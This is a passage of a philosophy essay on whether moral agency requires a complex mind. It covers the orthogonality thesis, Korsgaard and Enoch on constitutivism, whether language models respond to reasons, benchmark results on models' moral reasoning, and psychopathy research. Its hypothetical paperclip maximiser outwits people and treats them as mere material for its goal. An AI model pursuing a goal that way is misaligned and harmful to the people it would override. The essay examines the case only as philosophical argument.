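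Petersen tries to show that coherence rules out some final goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom thinks such a man could be perfectly good at means-ends reasoning. Petersen replies with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case, in which Hortense books painful surgery for next Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday arrives, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She looks more like two conflicting agents in one body than one agent with odd preferences.

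Hortense's goals are a problem because they conflict every week. A machine whose goal every day is to make paperclips has no such conflict. Deciding whether staples count would make its goal more precise without making it care about people. Even if it kept some people alive to use its paperclips, it would be preserving them as part of its product. Petersen accepts that coherence may not be enough, and mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering. He therefore also relies on beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to have. His later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), still describes it as unclear how an intelligent system could learn its final values.

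### Agents and shmagents

Some Kantians think that being an agent commits anyone, even Caligula, to morality. This is a form of constitutivism, the view that certain norms follow from what agency is. A house that doesn't keep out the rain is a bad house, because sheltering people is part of what a house is for. Similarly, if a certain standard is part of what acting is, anyone who acts is subject to that standard.

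Korsgaard's argument for this starts from a reflective being that asks whether its impulses give it reasons to act. What it counts as a reason depends on how it conceives of itself, for example as a friend or a teacher. I could give up any one of these identities, but I need some of them because I can't act without reasons. So if I value any of them, I must also value being a creature that needs reasons to act, which Korsgaard calls my humanity. Finally, she argues that reasons are public, so if my humanity gives me reasons, yours gives me reasons too. Caligula would reject this last step. He could admit that he values his own power to set goals and ask why he should value anyone else's.

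David Enoch raised a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if Korsgaard is right that agency requires a commitment to morality, a sceptic can say he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aims essential to agency. He doesn't care whether we call what he does "action", and he asks why he should be an agent instead.

Constitutivists can answer that the sceptic is already deliberating when he asks for a reason, so he can't stand outside agency. Enoch replies that being unable to stop an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to follow its rules. If you found yourself playing chess and couldn't stop, you might still have no reason to try for checkmate.

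A paperclip maximiser could simply make paperclips and be a shmagent without ever asking Enoch's question. If Korsgaard is right, it may not be an agent, but it could still exist and be just as complex. If it does reflect as she describes, then by her argument it is committed to valuing others, and it ignores this commitment. It might then be a moral agent that acts badly, provided it could have done otherwise. So Korsgaard's argument affects how we should classify the machine, but doesn't show that a complex mind must be moral, or even that it must be an agent.

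### What an imagined being can prove

Bostrom says that one can "easily conceive" of an AI that only wants to count grains of sand. But we can seem to conceive of things that are impossible. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it is true. We can imagine that it is, and we can imagine that some enormous number is an exception, but one of these is impossible.

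When we imagine a paperclip maximiser, we tend to picture a brilliant machine and add that it wants paperclips, without picturing how it came to understand people well enough to outwit them. If Railton's common root exists and a system can't learn to understand people without coming to care about them, then the learning we leave out would make the scenario impossible.

A coherent description of a complex mind without ethics is enough to refute the claim that complex minds are moral agents by definition. If the claim is that the laws of nature make them moral agents, evidence about how systems learn is more useful than such a description. The video game systems show that a system can be skilled without having a worthwhile goal, but only in a narrow setting.

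If the paperclip maximiser is possible in the relevant sense, and belongs in one of the first two rows of the table, then complexity is not sufficient for moral agency. Newborn babies already show that a complex brain isn't enough, but one could reply that their brains have not yet developed the right kind of complexity, which is whatever makes a being highly intelligent. The paperclip maximiser would be a counterexample to this reply, since it plans, predicts what people will do and understands the consequences of its actions.

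Only a simple moral agent would count against the claim that moral agency requires complexity. The orthogonality thesis would allow for one if it held, without exception, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. A system barely more intelligent than a thermostat could then have the final goal of treating everyone fairly. But Bostrom excludes such cases. He notes that complex motivations may take more memory than a very unintelligent system has, and that a system may not really have a motivation unless it is integrated with how the system makes decisions, which takes processing power. A concern for fairness is presumably complex in this way, because the system must represent different people and what each of them is due. Bostrom's qualification therefore fits the idea that moral agency needs a minimum of structure, though it doesn't establish how much.

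### Language models as an actual case

Philosophers disagree about whether large language models are complex systems without ethics. A language model is a program with adjustable values, often billions of them. Training sets these values so that the model can predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in human writing. To produce text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, usually at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. Text produced this way includes long and often sensible arguments about right and wrong.

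In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models can be morally responsible. He argues that a responsible agent must make commitments and be able to recognise them as its own, which requires states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22 degrees is about the temperature only because we interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks that a model's sentences likewise have meaning only because we interpret them. In one conversation a model may produce the statement that people ought to keep promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

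Keshet also argues that picking tokens at random isn't choosing, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result. This is true but doesn't settle much, since one can remove the randomness by setting a model to always take the most probable token. We would still need to know whether calculating the probabilities involves anything like weighing reasons. He thinks it doesn't, partly because training rewards a model for matching patterns in text, not for understanding them.

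In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) replies that people who argue this way confuse what training rewards with the mechanism it produces. Natural selection rewards reproduction, but it has produced animals that understand a good deal about the world. Similarly, the best way to predict what people write about promises may be to represent what a promise is. Sekatskaya cites research that has found states inside models that play the role of concepts such as honesty and risk. Whether these states amount to understanding is open to dispute, but we can't rule it out just by describing how the model was trained.

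Sekatskaya claims only that current models arguably show "some reasons-responsiveness". Her example is a model asked to judge a friend's mediocre novel. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but there is no fixed rule for being all three in this case, so the model has to work out what counts as honesty and harm and find a compromise. She treats agency as a spectrum and places current models somewhere in the middle. She thinks a fully developed digital agent would also need to start actions by itself, keep its beliefs and intentions over time, and have a stable personality.

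The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Keshet accepts that an action can be free even if its causes determined it, as long as the agent responds to reasons and regards the action as its own. Sekatskaya's conditions for full agency also include something like this ownership. They disagree mainly about whether current models respond to reasons at all. Even if Sekatskaya is right that they do, a model that adjusts its answer to a user's wishes and its developers' instructions may not be responding to any moral reason.

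### What tests of moral reasoning measure

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reanalyse MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, professional philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis should cover. Models' free answers covered about 60–75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar thought it unfair to compare free answers with checklists, so they had the models write checklists too. The table gives some of their results for 100 dilemmas, with the points weighted by importance.

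| Model | Coverage in the model's free answer | Coverage in the model's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' checklists also included many relevant points that the philosophers missed. In a separate comparison on 100 dilemmas, there were 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made, counted across 11 models. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than earlier studies suggested.

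The last two models in the table are much smaller than the others, with about 8 and 3 billion parameters. They do almost as well on the checklists but much worse in free answers. Listing relevant considerations therefore seems to require much less of a system than organising them into an answer, as Zhu and Lazar recognise. A longer checklist also has more chances to match the philosophers' points, and the scores depend on how the philosophers worded them. About 44% of the points broke the benchmark's rule that they should be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

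Zhu and Lazar also mention a less favourable 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. This is a reason to be careful about relying on the models' judgements, but it is weaker evidence that they are not agents, since irrelevant emotions sway people too.

High scores would not show that models are moral agents either. All three imagined beings in the first table could do equally well on MoReBench. The being that only predicts what people call wrong could predict what philosophers would put on a checklist, and the one that no moral reason can move could still write an excellent analysis. A lookup table could get full marks if someone could build one large enough. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare our tendency to find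 a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds. They argue that each capacity we attribute to a model needs its own evidence, though they don't think every impression of a mind is mistaken.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that making a commitment depends on one's position in a social practice, in which others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions and withdraw their trust. In his view, no evidence about an isolated system's behaviour could show that it has this position, however capable the system is. He leaves open whether future institutions could give this position to an artificial system.

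If he is right, two beings with the same internal structure could differ in moral agency because only one belongs to such a practice. But who belongs is not usually arbitrary. Parents start asking a child for her reasons when she becomes able to give them, so a being's capacities still matter to whether others should treat it as answerable.

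## Psychopathy as a test case

Psychopathy is a personality disorder typically marked by a lack of empathy and remorse, manipulation, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. Some philosophers think that psychopaths can't make moral judgements, even though they have human brains and clinicians often describe them as having normal or high intelligence. If these philosophers are right, psychopaths are real examples of complex minds without moral judgement, so we don't have to rely on imagined ones such as the paperclip maximiser.

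The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, compared one of his patients to a colour-blind man. A colour-blind man can learn to call the top traffic light "red" without seeing what other people see. Cleckley thought his patient could likewise talk about good and evil, although the words meant nothing to him and did not move him. Later experiments have only weakly supported this comparison.

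### Diagnosis

Psychologists usually diagnose psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. Robert Hare developed the original checklist in the late 1970s (University of Toronto, *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma*). An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items. Some items concern personality and emotion, such as superficial charm and lack of empathy, and others concern behaviour, such as impulsiveness and irresponsibility. The usual threshold is 30 points out of 40 (Sackris, *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*).

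People can reach a score of 30 in very different ways. In principle, someone could score 0 for both lack of remorse and lack of empathy and still score up to 36 on the other items. A diagnosis therefore doesn't guarantee that a person lacks the feelings that interest philosophers.

Diagnosed psychopaths are hard to recruit, so many researchers instead give students or other volunteers questionnaires that measure psychopathic traits, which vary throughout the population. A student who scores higher than most of her classmates may still be very unlike a violent offender who scores 35 on Hare's checklist.

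### Telling moral rules from conventions

Philosophers most often cite experiments that use the moral/conventional distinction. This is the difference between acts judged wrong whatever an authority says and acts judged wrong only because a rule forbids them. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues tested it by asking children whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. Most children said it would be all right to wear pyjamas to school if the rules allowed it, but still wrong to hit another child.

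In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris describes a five-year-old boy who told Turiel that hitting would be wrong even at a school that permitted it, because it hurts people, but that children could go naked on warm days if the rules allowed it. Turiel concluded that children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They think breaking a moral rule is more serious, and that it would be wrong in other places and at other times, whatever the teacher says. They explain that it is wrong because it harms others.

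In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this task to ten psychopaths at a secure treatment facility and concluded that they were significantly more likely than a comparison group to fail it. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Many philosophers took this as evidence that psychopaths don't understand morality.

Blair's study was small for so broad a conclusion. Sackris points out that only six of the ten men failed to draw the distinction as the comparison group did. Blair assessed the men from their files and left out four items of the checklist. Their adjusted scores averaged 31.6, so some of them may have fallen below the usual threshold of 30.

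Blair's psychopaths also failed in an unexpected way, by treating conventional rules like moral ones. They said that breaking conventional rules would be wrong even if an authority permitted it. One might expect someone with no grasp of morality to make the opposite mistake and treat hitting like wearing pyjamas, as fine if the teacher allows it. Perhaps the psychopaths couldn't tell the difference, but they also had a good reason to condemn everything, because their release might depend on seeming reformed.

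In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy. They made the offenders choose which acts were moral wrongs and which were only conventional ones, so that they could not call everything a moral wrong. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. IQ also predicted performance, so a low score may partly reflect difficulty with the task itself.

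This is much better evidence than Blair's, since the sample was about ten times as large and the offenders would have found it harder to fake concern. Psychopaths might still judge differently from other people, because someone can learn which acts people call moral wrongs without regarding those acts as wrong. But anyone who makes this objection can no longer use failure on the task as evidence that psychopaths lack moral judgement.

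Attempts to replicate Blair's result have produced mixed evidence, so Sackris's claim that they have failed "without exception" is too strong. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, cite several studies that found a link between psychopathy and difficulty with the distinction, and others that found none. The largest and best controlled of these studies found no overall effect.

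### Does the task measure moral judgement?

Blair's result would also matter less if people without psychopathy often failed to draw the distinction as Turiel describes. In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked people about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many thought whipping was wrong today but had been acceptable 300 years ago, when it was legal and common. The whipping harms the sailor in either century, so on Turiel's account people should have judged it wrong in both.

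The philosopher Shaun Nichols found the opposite mismatch. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water and then drinks it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, although it harms nobody. So people with ordinary views about right and wrong can judge a harmful act by the customs of its time, or consider a harmless act wrong whatever the authorities say.

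Sackris draws a more radical conclusion, that moral judgement is not a distinct kind of judgement at all. He argues as follows:

1. Psychopaths could have impaired moral judgement and intact general reasoning only if some part of the brain, or some set of emotions, were devoted to moral judgement.
2. No part of the brain or set of emotions is devoted to moral judgement.
3. Therefore, psychopaths can't have impaired moral judgement and intact general reasoning.

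He supports the claim that nothing is devoted to moral judgement with brain research in which different moral tasks involve different regions, all of which also have other uses. He also cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. We use both quick intuitions and slow reasoning for moral questions, but also to decide what to eat or how to invest our savings.

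Even if he is right about the brain, the first step of the argument is doubtful. No part of the brain is devoted to judging wine, but someone who loses her sense of smell may become hopeless at it while remaining an excellent judge of novels. She has lost information that matters much more for wine than for novels. Similarly, a psychopath could have the same general powers of judgement as other people but respond unusually weakly to their distress.

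Sackris anticipates part of this reply. He argues that if psychopaths' emotions were weak in general, psychopaths should also have trouble choosing food and clothes, because feelings help us make those choices too. This is a good objection to theories on which psychopaths have hardly any emotions. It is less effective against a theory on which they respond weakly only to distress in others, since people can choose food and clothes without thinking about anyone's distress.

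### Dilemmas and accidents

Other researchers have used dilemmas in which someone can save several people by killing one. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people. You can save them in the first case by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, and in the second by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find switching the trolley easier to accept than pushing the man. If psychopaths felt no aversion to killing, one might expect them to treat the two cases alike.

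Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders gave much the same pattern of answers to moral dilemmas as other offenders and healthy volunteers. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Other researchers have found that people with more psychopathic traits are more willing to kill one person to save five. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, list correlations between psychopathic traits and willingness to sacrifice one person that range from −0.33 to 0.38 across individual dilemma studies.

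Such willingness is hard to interpret. Someone may push the man on utilitarian grounds, because five deaths are worse than one, or out of callousness, because killing doesn't bother her. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, think callousness is the more likely explanation in psychopathy. They propose separating these motives by varying the dilemmas so that the action sometimes does more harm than good. A utilitarian would not support the action in those cases, but someone who simply didn't mind killing still might.

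The wording of the question may matter too. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 French students ten moral dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and you can divert them into a room where one patient is asleep. The students were asked whether diverting the fumes was acceptable and whether they would do it. Psychopathic traits predicted what students said they would do, but not what they found acceptable. For every ten additional points on the emotion and relationships part of the psychopathy questionnaire, the odds of choosing to sacrifice the one person rose by about half.

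This fits Cima and colleagues' view that the difference lies in motivation rather than judgement. But the students were healthy, 91 of them were women, and the effect was only modestly significant (p = 0.029). They also described what they would do in an imaginary hospital, which may differ from what they would do in a real one.

Liane Young and colleagues (2012) found unusual moral judgements in people with psychopathy. They gave 20 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic offenders stories about people who caused harm on purpose, tried and failed to cause it, caused it by accident, or did nothing harmful. In an accident story, for instance, a woman might put powder from a sugar jar into her friend's coffee without knowing it was poison. The two groups gave similar verdicts on everything except accidents, which the psychopathic offenders found more permissible.

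Young and colleagues suggest that the victim's suffering usually makes people judge an accident more harshly, and that psychopaths respond less to the suffering. They may well be right. But the woman with the sugar jar did nothing wrong if she had no reason to suspect poison, so the psychopaths' verdict is arguably the better one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that psychopaths judge unusually than that they judge badly.

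### Judging the victim's fear

Cardinale and Marsh thought earlier studies had missed a difference because they focused on physical harm. Even a person who feels nothing for victims can learn the rule against injuring people. It takes more understanding to see what is wrong with frightening someone who ends up unhurt.

In their first study, 40 students and other volunteers rated how acceptable it would be to make various remarks, such as "You better watch your back". The more psychopathic traits the volunteers reported, the more acceptable they found remarks that would frighten someone (r = 0.35). These traits were not significantly linked to how much importance the volunteers gave to harm on a separate questionnaire (r = −0.13).

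The two questionnaires differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, so Cardinale and Marsh wrote new stories for their second study, which had 39 participants. In one story, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock at him as hard as you can. You either knock him unconscious or deliberately just miss, and he either sees the rock coming or doesn't, so in the four versions he is hurt, frightened, both or neither.

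Cardinale and Marsh divided the participants into two halves by psychopathy score. Both halves judged it worse to hurt the stranger than to miss him without his noticing. The lower-scoring half also thought it worse to frighten him, but the higher-scoring half made no significant distinction between frightening him and missing him unnoticed. A third study with 51 participants showed the same pattern, although the difference between the halves was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052, compared with 0.027 in the second study).

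None of the participants had a diagnosis of psychopathy, and the difference appeared only when Cardinale and Marsh split them into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. They found no steady increase in tolerance of fear as psychopathy scores rose. They suggest that high scorers may reason differently, which would explain why the effect isn't gradual. This is possible, but splitting the sample in half treats someone just above the middle as more like the highest scorer than like someone just below the middle.

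In the second and third studies, overall psychopathy scores made no difference to how frightened participants thought the stranger was, which is important for the debate about blame. High scorers could tell that he was frightened, but his fear counted for less in their judgement of the act.

### Combining the studies

Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in all, of responses to moral dilemmas and of moral reasoning measured in Kohlberg's tradition. They left out the moral/conventional task. The table gives the average correlation between psychopathy and unusual or less advanced answers. The second and third rows together include more samples than the first because one sample did both kinds of task.

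| Studies included | Number of samples | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 0.14 |
| Dilemmas about sacrificing people | 17 | 0.16 |
| Moral reasoning | 11 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Published studies only | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies only | 7 | 0.03 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.14 is weak. If half of the people in a study were high in psychopathy and half of all participants gave unusual answers, it would mean that 57% of those high in psychopathy and 43% of the rest gave unusual answers. Colour-blindness produces a much sharper difference on a test of colour vision.

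An average this small could still hide a serious impairment in a few people, especially since the results varied greatly between studies. Researchers used a version of Hare's checklist in only eight of the samples, which had 344 people in total. The correlations in these samples ranged from −0.41 to 0.59, and the highest came from a sample of ten people. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about ordinary people with psychopathic traits than about diagnosed psychopaths.

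In 2020, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed research on clinically diagnosed psychopaths and, according to Sackris, concluded that psychopaths appear to be as capable as comparison groups of making moral judgements. Larsen goes further in his book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), where he claims that there is little science behind the diagnosis and questions whether courts and prisons should use it at all, The Marshall Project (2025) reports.

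If the diagnosis doesn't pick out a real disorder, "psychopaths" may have little in common except their records of bad behaviour, and averaging their results could hide several different conditions. That would make it harder to show either that psychopaths as a group lack moral judgement or that nobody with the diagnosis lacks it.

### Are psychopaths responsible for what they do?

Neil Levy and other philosophers have used the experiments to argue that psychopaths are not fully responsible. Their argument goes roughly like this:

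1. A full moral agent can understand moral wrongs as moral wrongs and not merely as things that are forbidden.
2. Psychopaths can't understand moral wrongs in this way.
3. Therefore, psychopaths are not full moral agents.

Levy argues that psychopaths lack the moral knowledge that responsibility requires, and so can't control their actions in the light of moral reasons. Suppose a man parks on a double yellow line and then robs an old woman. If he sees both acts only as breaking rules that other people have made, he may know that the robbery carries a heavier penalty, but not that it wrongs her in a way that the parking doesn't.

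In 2004, Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett drew a legal conclusion from a similar argument. They held that psychopaths don't understand in the relevant sense why their crimes are wrong, so it is unjust to punish them as though they deserved it. But they thought society could still detain dangerous psychopaths in self-defence, much as it can quarantine someone with an infectious disease who has done nothing to deserve losing his freedom.

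The claim that psychopaths can't recognise moral wrongs has become much harder to defend since 2004. Fine and Kennett could reasonably rely on Blair's study then, but Aharoni and colleagues' results give little reason to think that most psychopaths lack this ability. The argument could still apply to particular people who do lack it.

Matthew Talbert rejects the argument even for those people. He thinks a wrongdoer who cannot see that he is doing wrong can still deserve blame if he can judge what reasons he has and act on those judgements. The robber knows that the old woman objects and that she will be frightened and poorer, but he decides that none of this is a reason to leave her alone. In Talbert's view, the robbery shows that he regards her interests as unimportant, and she can properly resent him for it. A bear that takes her groceries does not show this, because it makes no judgement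 about whether her interests matter.

Levy replied in 2014 that a person's action can express contempt for something only if he understands what that thing is. A psychopath who has never properly appreciated what it is to be terrified doesn't express the same thing by frightening the old woman as someone who has. Levy also argues that psychopaths have difficulty imagining themselves in the past and future, so they may not understand what it is to have a life with plans, or how badly a crime can damage that life.

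This is a reasonable point about how much blame a psychopath deserves, but it doesn't show that he deserves none. The robber may not understand terror fully and still know that the woman badly wants him to stop. Cardinale and Marsh's high scorers seem to have been in this position on a small scale, since they recognised the stranger's fear but gave it little weight. It would be natural for the stranger to resent that. (Of course, they were imagining throwing a rock at him, and most of them would presumably never do it.)

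Even if Talbert is right about blame, the robber might not be a moral agent. If he can never treat another person's interests as a reason, he is answerable for what he does but can't act for moral reasons, which makes him the opposite of the dog that comforts its owner.

### An impaired capacity

Victor Kumar argues that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. Sackris reports that Kumar credits them with "proto moral judgments". Kumar thinks we ordinarily treat moral norms as serious, generally applicable, independent of authority and objective. Someone might treat a norm in only some of these ways, for instance by agreeing that stealing is wrong everywhere, whatever the law says, but regarding it as hardly more serious than being late.

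Larsen (2022), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, also proposes a difference in degree, but for a different reason. Psychopaths seem to feel some emotions, such as fear, more weakly than other people. If moral judgement depends on emotion, weaker emotions should produce slightly unusual judgements rather than none, and this is what many of the experiments have found. Larsen thinks that researchers have looked for a complete inability to make moral judgements because they assumed that psychopaths have no emotions.

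This proposal fits the small average effect, but it is hard to test. Almost any small difference would support it, and researchers could attribute a finding of no difference to an insensitive test. The proposal would be more informative if Larsen could predict which judgements should differ and by how much. Cardinale and Marsh made this kind of prediction when they expected a difference in judgements about fear but not about injury.

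If moral agency has a threshold and comes in degrees above it, a mildly impaired psychopath could be above the threshold but somewhat less responsible than other people, while a severely impaired one could be below it. A court couldn't tell which from the diagnosis alone, so it would have to find out what the particular defendant can understand.

### Is the missing part emotional or rational?

Philosophers who think that psychopaths have a moral deficit disagree about what causes it. Blair attributes it to an emotional deficit. In his early work, he proposed that distress signals, such as a crying face, normally make an attacker stop. A child who sees others cry after she hits them comes to feel bad about hitting, and later about the thought of hitting. If the signals have little effect on her, she can still learn that adults forbid hitting, but she won't feel that it is bad.

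Blair and colleagues tested part of this in 1997 by measuring skin conductance, which rises slightly with emotional arousal. They showed pictures to 18 imprisoned psychopaths and a comparison group. The psychopaths responded less to crying faces but normally to threatening pictures, such as a shark's open mouth. This supports a specific weakness rather than a general lack of emotion. But the sample was small, and a weaker physical response to crying faces does not by itself show a lack of moral judgement.

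Larsen objects that Blair makes negative emotions too central to good behaviour. Some people give up meat because they care about the environment, without needing fear or distress to restrain them. People also sometimes join in bullying because they are afraid of becoming the next victim, so a weaker response to negative emotion should sometimes make people behave better. Blair could answer that his account is about responses to other people's distress, and that the frightened bully is responding to a danger to himself.

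Nichols instead thinks moral judgement depends both on knowing rules and on having feelings that support them. The spitting guest breaks a rule of manners, but people don't think the host's permission makes it all right, because they also find the act disgusting. On this view, psychopaths know the rule against hitting people but lack the feeling that would make them treat it as more than a convention. Nichols uses them to argue against moral rationalism, the view that moral judgement comes from reason. If psychopaths reason as well as other people and still fail to make moral judgements, then moral judgement requires more than reason.

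The argument only works if psychopaths reason as well as other people, but Heidi Maibom argues that they have problems with practical reason. They tend to overestimate their abilities, abandon their own plans, and stick to a course of action after it has stopped working. In a 1987 experiment by Joseph Newman and colleagues, prisoners could win or lose money by turning over cards, and the chance of losing rose as the game went on. The psychopaths played for longer and lost more than the other prisoners. When everyone had to pause after each card and look at the results, the psychopaths did no worse than the others.

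A person who can't pay attention to reasons that concern his own money may well overlook reasons that concern other people. But many people gamble too long or give up on their plans without being indifferent to others, so Maibom has to explain why impaired practical reason has such a specific effect in psychopaths. The pause in the card game also suggests that psychopaths could use the information when something made them look at it. If their moral failings had the same source, stopping to think about the victim should help, but there is little evidence that it does.

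Kennett defends the rational view by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others are thinking or feeling, yet care a great deal about treating them fairly and may work hard to find out what they ought to do. Psychopaths are often good at reading people and use this skill to manipulate them. Kennett concludes that psychopaths lack a concern to act on reasons, and that empathy is not the basis of moral agency.

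The comparison between psychopathy and autism shows that skill at reading minds is neither enough for moral concern nor always needed for it. It is a weaker objection to Blair, who distinguishes working out what someone feels from being upset by it. He found that autistic children could tell moral rules from conventional ones and responded to pictures of people in distress. If these findings are right, autistic children have the emotional response that he thinks psychopaths lack.

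Brain scans have not settled the matter, because they have not clearly shown whether the damage is in a region involved in emotion. Blair has pointed to the amygdala, which is involved in fear, but researchers have also implicated parts of the frontal lobes and other areas. Larsen's *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* describes a survey of 38 studies of brain structure, which reported 791 results between them. About 64% of these results showed no significant link with psychopathy, but in reviews of the research, on average only about 9% of the reported results were null.

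This is good evidence that the reviews were misleading. There may still be something to find, because chance alone should make only about 5% of results significant, and here 36% were. But Larsen points out that the significant results often went in opposite directions, and that drug use, medication or head injuries could explain them. So far, no one has identified a part of the brain whose absence makes someone a psychopath.

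The experiments on judgement don't settle the matter either. Cardinale and Marsh's results fit the emotional view, but someone who doesn't treat another person's fear as a reason could give the same answers without any emotional deficit. Emotion and reason also may not be separate parts. A child may first notice that other people's interests are reasons because their distress upsets her, and later be able to respond to those reasons when nobody is distressed.

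### Consequences for complexity

If some psychopaths can't make moral judgements, they would show that a complex human brain and ordinary intelligence are not sufficient for moral agency. They would be stronger evidence of this than newborn babies are, because a psychopath can plan, argue and understand what he is doing to his victims.

Such people would also show that some specific part of the mind is necessary for moral judgement, at least in humans, but not that it is sufficient. If the missing part is distress at other people's distress, it might be quite simple, and perhaps rats have something like it. But to judge that it was wrong to rob the old woman, a person also has to understand what robbery is and who did what to whom.

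The dispute about emotion and reason affects how much structure psychopaths are likely to lack. An automatic aversion to another person's crying might require little structure. The ability to notice reasons of many kinds, compare them and keep acting on them probably requires much more. If Maibom and Kennett are right, psychopaths lack something complex, which would fit the claim that moral agents need a complex mind of the right kind.

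If psychopaths can make moral judgements, as most of the evidence suggests, they are not a counterexample. Those who can also act on these judgements are complex moral agents who often behave badly, like the murderer who could have stopped himself. Any who can never act on them are not moral agents, but the experiments on judgement can't show this because they don't test whether people can act on their judgements.

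Sackris's view would even give some support to the claim that moral agency requires complexity. If human beings have no separate faculty for moral judgement and use their general powers of judgement instead, then our moral judgement needs as much structure as those general powers do, which could be a great deal. It would still not follow that every possible moral agent must work in the same way, since a simpler being might have a narrow faculty for moral judgement that we lack.

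Psychopaths don't refute the claim that complexity is necessary in either case, because only a simple moral agent could refute it, and psychopaths are not simple. Brain injuries are more relevant, since they can remove some of a person's structure, and we can then see whether her moral judgement survives. Sackris mentions a man who had lost his entire limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion that includes the amygdala, but whose conception of morality was unaffected. If the description is accurate, moral judgement doesn't need everything in a normal brain, at least once a person has learned it. But the man still had the rest of his brain, so his case doesn't show how much less would be enough.

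## Whether ethics itself depends on complexity

The claim that ethics requires complexity may not be about moral agents. It could mean that nothing would be good or bad in a world of simple beings, that simple beings couldn't treat each other well, or that moral problems are too hard for a simple being to solve. One can accept any of these claims and reject the other two.

### A world with one creature in it

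Imagine a world where the only living thing is a small creature lying on a hot rock. It feels pain and can't move, and no other creature will ever exist. Is its pain bad?

Moral realists can hold that ethics doesn't depend on complexity, since they think some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. G. E. Moore went further in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He compared a beautiful world with a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful world exist even if nobody would ever see either. If he was right, there could be value without any minds, and so without complex ones.

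Constructivists think that value comes from the attitudes of beings that value things. Sharon Street holds that nothing was valuable before there were living things to value it, but she doesn't think that all valuing is sophisticated. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she describes a basic tendency to experience something as called for, without reflecting on it or putting it into words. So although nobody in the creature's world makes judgements, the creature may itself be the valuer if its pain includes an urge to get off the rock, and its pain may then be bad for it. A constructivist who counted only reflective judgements as valuing would disagree, and would hold that value requires whatever structure reflection requires.

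Even if the creature's pain is bad, nobody in this world has a duty to lift the creature off the rock, because nobody could. At most, someone able to help would have a duty to do so if she came along, but nobody has that duty until she arrives. So the part of ethics that consists of duties and blame requires agents, and therefore whatever complexity agents require.

All this assumes that a creature can be both simple and in pain, which may be impossible. Several theories of consciousness would attribute consciousness to a handful of neurons, but Herzog and colleagues saw that as a reason to doubt the theories. If suffering requires a rich nervous system, a world of very simple things contains no suffering, and its only value may be the kind that Moore believed in. Pain would still be bad because of how it feels, and complexity would matter only because feeling requires it.

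### Complexity as something valuable

Vidal and Delahaye claim in *Universal Ethics* (2019) that organised complexity is valuable in itself. They want an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, including machines and extraterrestrials. They point out that we generally value things that took a long time to produce and have many finely adjusted parts, such as living beings, books and scientific theories. In their view, these things are valuable because of their long computational history, which logical depth measures, and not because of how much information they contain.

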